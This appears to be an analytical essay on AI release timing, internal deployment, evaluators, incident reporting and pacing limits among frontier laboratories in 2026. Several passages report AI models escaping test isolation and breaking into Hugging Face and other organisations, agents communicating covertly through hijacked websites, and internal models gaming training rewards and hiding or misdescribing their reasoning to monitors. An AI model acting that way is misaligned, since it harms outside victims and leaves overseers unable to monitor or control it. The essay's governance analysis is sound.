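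### How well the argument holds when rivals are close

The gap between internal and public models depends on the best model the public can use, whoever made it. Suppose a laboratory's internal model scores 70 on some index, its last release scores 60, and a rival's public model scores 67. A delay then leaves the public three points behind instead of ten. In Lifland's main example, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the first version of Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated network attack. But that test did not measure how much Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's own research, which matters more to his argument.

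A developer can release a model and still use it to build the next one, which is a harder problem for Lifland. Release reduces the danger he describes only if outsiders learn something from it and then get the developer to change course. One reader of his post guessed that a takeover by an internally deployed model is much more likely than one by a released model. That would strengthen the case for limiting internal use, but it would not by itself be a reason to release models sooner.

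Delaying a release may also lead a laboratory to slow its internal work, which Lifland concedes could make the delay worthwhile. OpenAI's conduct in September, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, fits this possibility. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's own account, reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days that month after one got past its network restrictions. The same worries about control lay behind both decisions, so OpenAI might have paused training even if it had released the model. But the episode shows that a company can slow its releases and its internal work at the same time, as Lifland recommends.

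### The incidents of summer 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, before any customer had access to the models involved. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was running cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

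Postponing the models' public release would not have prevented the attack, because it happened while OpenAI was still testing them. Nor would a later release have prevented Claude models from breaching three organisations during Anthropic's tests, or a fourth case that Anthropic disclosed in September. Delaying a release for extra testing could increase this danger if the laboratory runs more tests of the same kind without containing them better.

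These incidents support Lifland's claim that serious harm can come before release. They also contradict his assumption that internal use causes no direct harm, since a test directly harmed Hugging Face. Because of that assumption, he worries that holding developers liable for damage would delay public releases without affecting internal use. But a well-written liability law could give laboratories a reason to be careful with models they have not released.

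The incidents are much weaker evidence for the rest of his argument. The models broke rules while pursuing a task, and nothing OpenAI has published shows them passing bad goals on to a successor. Releasing them sooner would not have prevented the break-ins either.

The public learned about the incidents without having access to the models. The companies published accounts, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, worked with Redwood Research to document the Hugging Face attack. But the information came out slowly and in pieces. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI's agents had also used more than ten other websites for unsanctioned communication. In the spring, they took over a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents. OpenAI officials knew about the German site for weeks without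 disclosing it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

If the main danger lies in models that the public can't use, outsiders could inspect the laboratories. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions.

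Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up its right to block their reports, though it can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Anthropic gives other evaluators less favorable terms. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish them.

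Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who welcomed the step but objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A rough calculation supports him. If each researcher read 100 records of test runs a day, the team would need 235 working days to read the 141,000 runs that Anthropic reviewed when it discovered its first three breaches. Software can do much of the sorting, but then the evaluators depend on it to pick out the runs that deserve a closer look.

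Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a different weakness, because Anthropic pays Accenture for its work and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

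OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees reluctant to talk to evaluators, who depend on employees to know where to look.

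Even with a company's full cooperation, evaluators can learn only part of what a release reveals. They can examine an internal incident, question the staff responsible and judge whether the company's reasoning is sound, but they cannot reproduce what millions of people do with a model. They would probably have been no better than OpenAI's own testers at predicting a problem like GPT-4o's flattery.

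### Reports and rules that do not wait for release

Mandatory incident reports would let outsiders learn of internal failures that a company might not disclose voluntarily. In September OpenAI asked Congress for national rules that would require such reports, as well as independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). These evaluations could delay public release without restricting internal use, unless the law counts internal use as deployment.

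A reporting rule also needs a sensible threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* notes that an AI safety bill proposed by Anthropic applies only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might fall below that, depending on whether officials count actual or potential harm. Near misses are the most useful incidents to report because people can learn from them before anyone dies. It would therefore make sense to set a lower threshold for reports than for penalties.

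Several laws apply mainly when a developer releases a model. Lifland lists the European Union's AI Act, which sets conditions for offering the most powerful models on the EU market, and California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks and evaluations before they publicly deploy a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements from the start of 2027. Lifland thinks such laws may do more harm than good, though he is far from confident.

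His description of SB 53 leaves out a provision that partly addresses his argument. The law also requires large developers to send California's emergency services office periodic summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries go to officials, so they do little to inform the public, but a company cannot avoid this duty by not releasing a model.

It is practical for lawmakers to tie duties to release because everyone can see when it happens. Internal use is much harder to observe or even define. A rule that began when employees started using a model for their ordinary work would have missed the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. To cover such cases, the duties would have to begin during training.

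OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a laboratory should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI concedes that these documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The company has also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In the September incident, it took OpenAI about two and a half hours to stop the run.

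News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that at the end of November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits, under which developers would have to show they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour before building more powerful ones. OpenAI suggested comparing models using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other tests. A laboratory can measure perplexity during training, so a limit based on it could apply long before any decision to release the model. Inspectors would still need access to check the figures. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in AI research also applies regardless of release, but it binds only Anthropic.

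### Models that staff doubt anyone can release

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think researchers will solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

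The sources gave two technical reasons. First, as models improve, they become better at earning rewards in training by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. Second, the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Laboratories have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, so they would lose one of their main safeguards if such concealment became common.

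An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Two dozen people are a lot for a news story, but they are a small share of the thousands who work at the two companies, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. Outsiders cannot test the models to check these people's claims. The general claim that the companies hold much stronger models has some public support. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of mathematical results.

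If the sources are right, rivals' sale of comparable models is less reassuring than it seems, because all of these models may be far behind those the leading laboratories use internally. People can then see the harms of the public models but not those of the models the companies use for research.

Staff at the companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Customers might get some of the models' abilities through products for business, science or mathematics. This would limit misuse, and it might be the right choice for a model that nobody can control once it is public. But it is close to the outcome Lifland fears most, because the delay in his formula would never end. Business Today's *Stop training new models* adds that researchers consider internal testing and use risky too. If a model is too dangerous to sell, using it to develop its successor may also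 be too dangerous.

### Whether people act on what they see

The case for letting the public see harms early depends on somebody then acting on them. When users complained about a GPT-4o update, OpenAI withdrew it within days, but it could do that alone and with little sacrifice. Changes that require more sacrifice or a law are harder to make, and the record for 2026 is mixed.

The companies did change some of their behaviour. In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model because of cyber concerns. A month later the company called for binding national rules. It also backed four bills in California, some of which it had previously lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful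 AI Models*. California's governor signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent evaluations and audits of AI. The other two concerned biological threats and protecting children who use chatbots.

More than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories also responded, signing a letter in July that asked for ways to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents, were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time.

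Binding federal law has moved much more slowly, and the White House accord that followed in September is voluntary. After the Axios report, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees.

The companies' responses grew stronger between July and November as the incidents accumulated, which doesn't look like simple habituation. But they mostly changed how they train and contain models, and they kept launching new ones. Most of these responses also followed harm done by unreleased models, so they are poor evidence that the public needs a release before it will react. An attack with a named victim may prompt more action than a gradual rise in fraud that nobody can trace to a particular model.

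Favoring an early disaster means accepting certain harm to real people in exchange for a political reaction that may never come or may be badly aimed. The June order that cut off every customer's access to Fable came within days, although Anthropic's tests suggested the bypass that prompted it added almost no risk. Some people still conclude that an early disaster would be worth having, because a weaker model would do less damage and the shock would force governments to act.

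## How one laboratory's delay changes what its rivals do

Some of what rival laboratories learn from a release helps them build their own models. A delay withholds that help, which can slow their research, but it also gives them more time to sell to customers who are waiting for the release.

### What rivals gain from a release

Laboratories have more ideas than they can test, so a release helps competitors by showing that an idea works, even if it doesn't reveal the method. When OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it kept most of the details private but showed that results improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Qi (2026) describes in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* as matching o1 on key benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek may have started work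 on the approach before OpenAI's announcement, but afterwards it could spend money on it with more confidence.

Competitors can also distil a released model by training their own on its replies. A laboratory can hinder this by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is usually more useful for training than the answer alone. Outsiders cannot distil an unreleased model unless someone steals it.

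A released model can also help a competitor's staff with their research. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers credited AI with much of the increase. Tech Trenches adds that the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A rival that can buy an equally good model may speed up its own research similarly, unless its internal models are already as good.

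Some pressure comes from the market alone. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks, Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI and moved resources from planned products to speed up the company's response. A rival only has to hear about a new model to react this way, so a heavily publicized limited release could have much the same effect as a general one.

### Whether a delay slows them

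The earlier formula for misuse treated the date of an equal rival model as fixed. If rivals copy from released models, a delay moves that date. Suppose a rival could match a new model by its own work in *I* months, or by copying in *C* months after the release, whichever comes first. A delay of *D* months then sets the rival back by

$$\min(I,\; D + C) - \min(I,\; C)$$

If a rival needs eight months to match a model independently but only four to copy it after release, an immediate release lets the rival catch up in month four. A two-month delay postpones that to month six. A six-month delay postpones it only to month eight, when the rival would finish its own work anyway, so delaying longer gains nothing more.

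Copying therefore strengthens the case for delay. In the earlier example of 100 extra frauds a month, a six-month delay avoided only 400 frauds, because an equal model without safeguards became public in month four. If that model's makers had to copy the delayed model, theirs would not appear until month eight, and the delay would avoid all 600 frauds.

If the rival needs only three months of independent work, no delay slows it. Something like this seems to have happened in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and Google released models while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Those models must have been well into development before OpenAI announced its decision.

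A laboratory that delays a release can also lose its lead in the market. Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models from February 2026 until June. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes a post of 21 October in which Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially, so he had a reason to emphasise the loss. He gave no figure for it in that sentence, but the claim is plausible because OpenAI launched the comparable GPT-5.5 during those months.

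Anthropic's researchers could use the model before June, so the delay probably reduced the company's research lead less than its commercial lead. If a model doubled the pace of research, a lab with exclusive use of it for four months would gain four months on a rival working at the old pace. Anthropic's actual gain must have been smaller, since OpenAI also had strong internal models.

### GPT-4 and the forecasters

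OpenAI considered the effect on rivals before it released GPT-4. According to the system card in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), training ended in August 2022, about seven months before the launch on 14 March 2023. OpenAI said it spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvement before the launch. It took that long partly because of "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would intensify the race between laboratories, lower safety standards and bring powerful AI closer.

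OpenAI asked expert forecasters how changing the timing of GPT-4's launch, the publicity around it and the way the model was sold would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months.

The system card does not include the size of the reduction the forecasters expected, and OpenAI called its approach experimental. Since the longer delay never happened, nobody can check the prediction. OpenAI also warned in the system card that quiet publicity has limited effect when a product offers new abilities that people can easily try.

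OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while GPT-4 was still unreleased, as a research preview built on the weaker GPT-3.5. Within weeks, Google's management had reportedly declared a "code red". By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, rivals had already seen how much demand there was for such a product, so delaying GPT-4 another six months would have hidden less from them than the same delay a year earlier. It would still have denied them access to GPT-4's abilities. OpenAI also expected GPT-4's main international effect to be higher demand for competing products in other countries, which a delay would at least have postponed.

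### Why competitors release too early

Suppose two laboratories each have a model that works but needs three more months of safety work, which would also make it more useful. Customers would spend $100 million on such models now, or $120 million on the improved versions. If one laboratory releases first, it wins 70 per cent of the market and keeps it. The laboratory that comes second gets 30 per cent of $120 million. One laboratory's earnings then depend on what the other does:

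| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory releases now | $50 million | $70 million |
| Laboratory waits | $36 million | $60 million |

Each laboratory earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release unfinished models and earn $50 million each, although they would each earn $60 million if both waited. If only one laboratory waits, it loses $14 million, its rival earns an extra $20 million, and the public still gets one unfinished model.

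The result depends on how much of the market the laboratory that releases first keeps. If it keeps 55 per cent, a laboratory whose rival waits earns $55 million by releasing and $60 million by waiting. If the rival releases, the laboratory earns $50 million by releasing at the same time and $54 million by waiting. Both laboratories therefore prefer to wait. A laboratory loses less by waiting when customers switch easily between models.

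A fee on unfinished models could have the same effect. If the fee is more than $14 million, each laboratory prefers to wait whatever the other does. If it is between $10 million and $14 million, each prefers to wait only if it expects the other to wait too, so the outcome depends heavily on whether each can check that the other is waiting.

Qi develops the idea into what economists call a preemption game, in a preprint that has not been through peer review. Two firms start work at the same moment, and each chooses a release time *t*. The quality *q* of their models rises with time, but by less and less. Firm *i* earns

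$$\pi_i = e^{-r t_i} \times v(q(t_i)) \times s_i$$

The first term discounts later income at rate *r*. The second is what customers will pay for a model of that quality. The third is the firm's market share, which is *α* for the first to release, 1 − *α* for the second, and one half if they release at the same time. Each release also harms society, though less as quality improves, and the firms ignore this harm.

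If both firms planned to release on the same day, either could gain by going a moment earlier, so the planned date keeps moving forward. It stops at the time *t*\* when leading is worth no more than coming second with a better model:

$$\alpha\, e^{-r t^*} v(q(t^*)) = (1-\alpha) \max_{t > t^*} e^{-r t} v(q(t))$$

In the preprint's example, *α* is 0.7, *r* is 0.1 and quality is 1 − *e*⁻ᵗ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The units of time are arbitrary. A firm with no competitor would release at 2.40, when quality has reached 0.91, and the best time for society is 2.64. Competition brings the release forward to 0.38, when quality is only 0.32. Qi compares four ways to correct this:

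| Rule | Release time | Quality at release | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.587 |
| Mandatory wait after announcing a model | 0.38 | 0.17 | −1.144 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.109 |
| Voluntary commitments that firms can enforce | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.702 |
| Minimum standard | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.705 |

A minimum standard works best because no firm can win the race with a model it isn't allowed to release. A tax makes a poor model less profitable but leaves the reward for releasing first in place. Voluntary commitments help only if each firm can see when another breaks its promise and can punish it.

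Qi argues in the preprint that a mandatory wait makes things worse than no rule. A firm has to freeze its model when it announces that the model is ready, so Qi expects both firms to announce earlier, with worse models. However, the preprint's payoffs do not support this. A wait of length *Δ* multiplies every payoff by the same factor, *e*^(−*rΔ*), so it changes neither firm's preferences. The firms would still announce at 0.38 and would release the same models slightly later. The result for society would be about −0.58, marginally better than with no rule. A wait during which nobody may improve the model is wasteful, but Qi's argument does not show that it is harmful.

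The claim that both firms release at 0.38 has a similar problem. If a firm expected its rival to release then, it would earn 0.15 by releasing at the same time and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40. In the usual solution to such a game, one firm releases early and the other follows much later, so the damage without a rule would be smaller than the table suggests.

The model also assumes that better AI is always safer, and that a perfectly developed AI does no harm. This fits an agent that exceeds its instructions because its developer rushed it, but not a hacking tool, which may become more dangerous as it improves. The model also leaves out the possibility that rivals copy from a release, which would give the leader another reason to wait.

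Qi thinks Anthropic's behavior confirmed the theory in February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment to pause if safety measures lagged behind capabilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. But by the autumn Anthropic was delaying its next model without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

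Amodei's essay of 30 November describes four separate measures, which affect competitors in different ways:

| Measure | Who waits | Likely effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model starts in January, not November | Everyone | They gain at least six weeks on Anthropic |
| No general release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Customers | They have less to copy and less competition |
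| Later full internal deployment of one frontier model | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic's research gets less help |
| No use of a new model in capability research for 14 days | Anthropic's researchers | Each new model helps Anthropic slightly later |

According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the 14-day wait begins when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Work on alignment and security is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend the wait.

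Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can't tell how much safer the model weights are without knowing how serious those issues were. Better protection against theft would at least block one way for a rival to catch up without doing any research.

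Anthropic's shares rose after news of the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that they were up about 7 per cent when the market opened, and ABC News reports that they closed up 15.9 per cent at $106.45. But the rise is weak evidence of what the delay will cost. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Careful investors would also have known about the training delay already, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its October prospectus, where it warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

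The blog's author makes the same objection to the 14-day wait as to the training delay, which is that outsiders can't verify it. The essay does not say that anyone will check which jobs use a new model or publish a log of them. Anthropic also decides for itself where safety research ends and capability research begins. Verification matters to competitors as well as to the public, because a rival that might match Anthropic's restraint has to know that it is real.

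In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. METR's researchers inside Anthropic could probably tell whether a large training run had begun, since it uses a great deal of computing power for weeks. Small experiments that use a new model during its first 14 days would be much harder for six people to find.

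### How much six weeks changes

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, given how close together the American companies are. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. That fraction shows how much of its lead Anthropic would lose, but not how much time everyone else would gain.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's postponed training run delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic continues its research during the delay, so the later run can presumably start with better methods.

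The 14-day wait looks more useful in the same model. If it stayed in force throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are very uncertain, and they assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model.

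In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. By these estimates, none of the measures comes close to providing that much time. Lifland believes even a year or two would be too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

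Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He hopes instead that competitors will imitate Anthropic's good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators after Anthropic did is some evidence that competitors do imitate each other. But a costly delay is harder to imitate than hosting evaluators, and OpenAI's own delays in August and September came before Anthropic's essay, so they were not a response to it.

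Amodei also concedes that a company influences others more strongly when it leads, but that leading "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, thinks this is a bad tradeoff. In his view, Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so rivals who copy both its speed and its caution end up in more danger. He notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. He would also like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The objection about authoritarian states would then no longer apply, leaving only Amodei's beliefs that the benefits are great and that his company can build AI safely. Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain the second belief.

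### Limits that bind every laboratory

In the two-laboratory example, a firm that pauses alone loses $14 million, but if both pause, each earns $10 million. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". In November, OpenAI made two proposals toward such pacing.

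On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put forward the common limits based partly on perplexity. Before going past one, developers might have to find a successor to reading a model's written reasoning, for instance. Perplexity comes from the probability *p* that a model gives to each token, or piece of text, that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens,

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln p_k$$

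The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, where a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI saw major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. It expects more between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

Laboratories could not compare these figures directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss per token of 1.0, and the one that splits it into 1,250 has a loss per token of 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve that problem. Developers would also have to agree on a shared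 test text, because OpenAI's figures come from its own private code.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity misses everything a model learns after pretraining. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly. They think a perplexity limit is worth having but not as good as other proposals. Lifland favours a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. A METR employee whom thezvi quotes thinks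 a perplexity limit has an advantage over such a cap, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using the same computing power more efficiently.

Pachocki judged it worthwhile for OpenAI to publish its scores, even though this gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of any other developer agreeing to the limits. OpenAI then said on 30 November that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement includes no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Anthropic's measures do have dates and durations, but they bind only Anthropic.

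*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a more complete scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work too, so the leader doesn't lose its place by reporting a danger. They all resume only after adequate precautions are in place.

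Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the weakest, only public pressure makes developers pause. The other three rely, in turn, on an agreement that developers sign, a shared auditor who tests all their models, and a law. The stronger versions deal better with a company that would rather not find a danger in its own model. A drawback of all four is that telling rivals a model has a dangerous ability also tells them that the ability is possible. The warning would have to describe the danger without revealing how the ability was achieved.

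Competition law is another obstacle. Competitors that agree to hold back products may be restricting supply, which the law generally forbids even if the companies mean well. Alaga and Schuett highlight this as a problem any scheme must solve, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. A legal requirement would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than a private agreement with its rivals.

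An American law would not bind Chinese laboratories. With a lead of six to twelve months, American companies could all wait six weeks and remain ahead, but they would lose that lead if they all waited several years. Long delays therefore require an agreement with China that gives each country some way to check the other's training runs.
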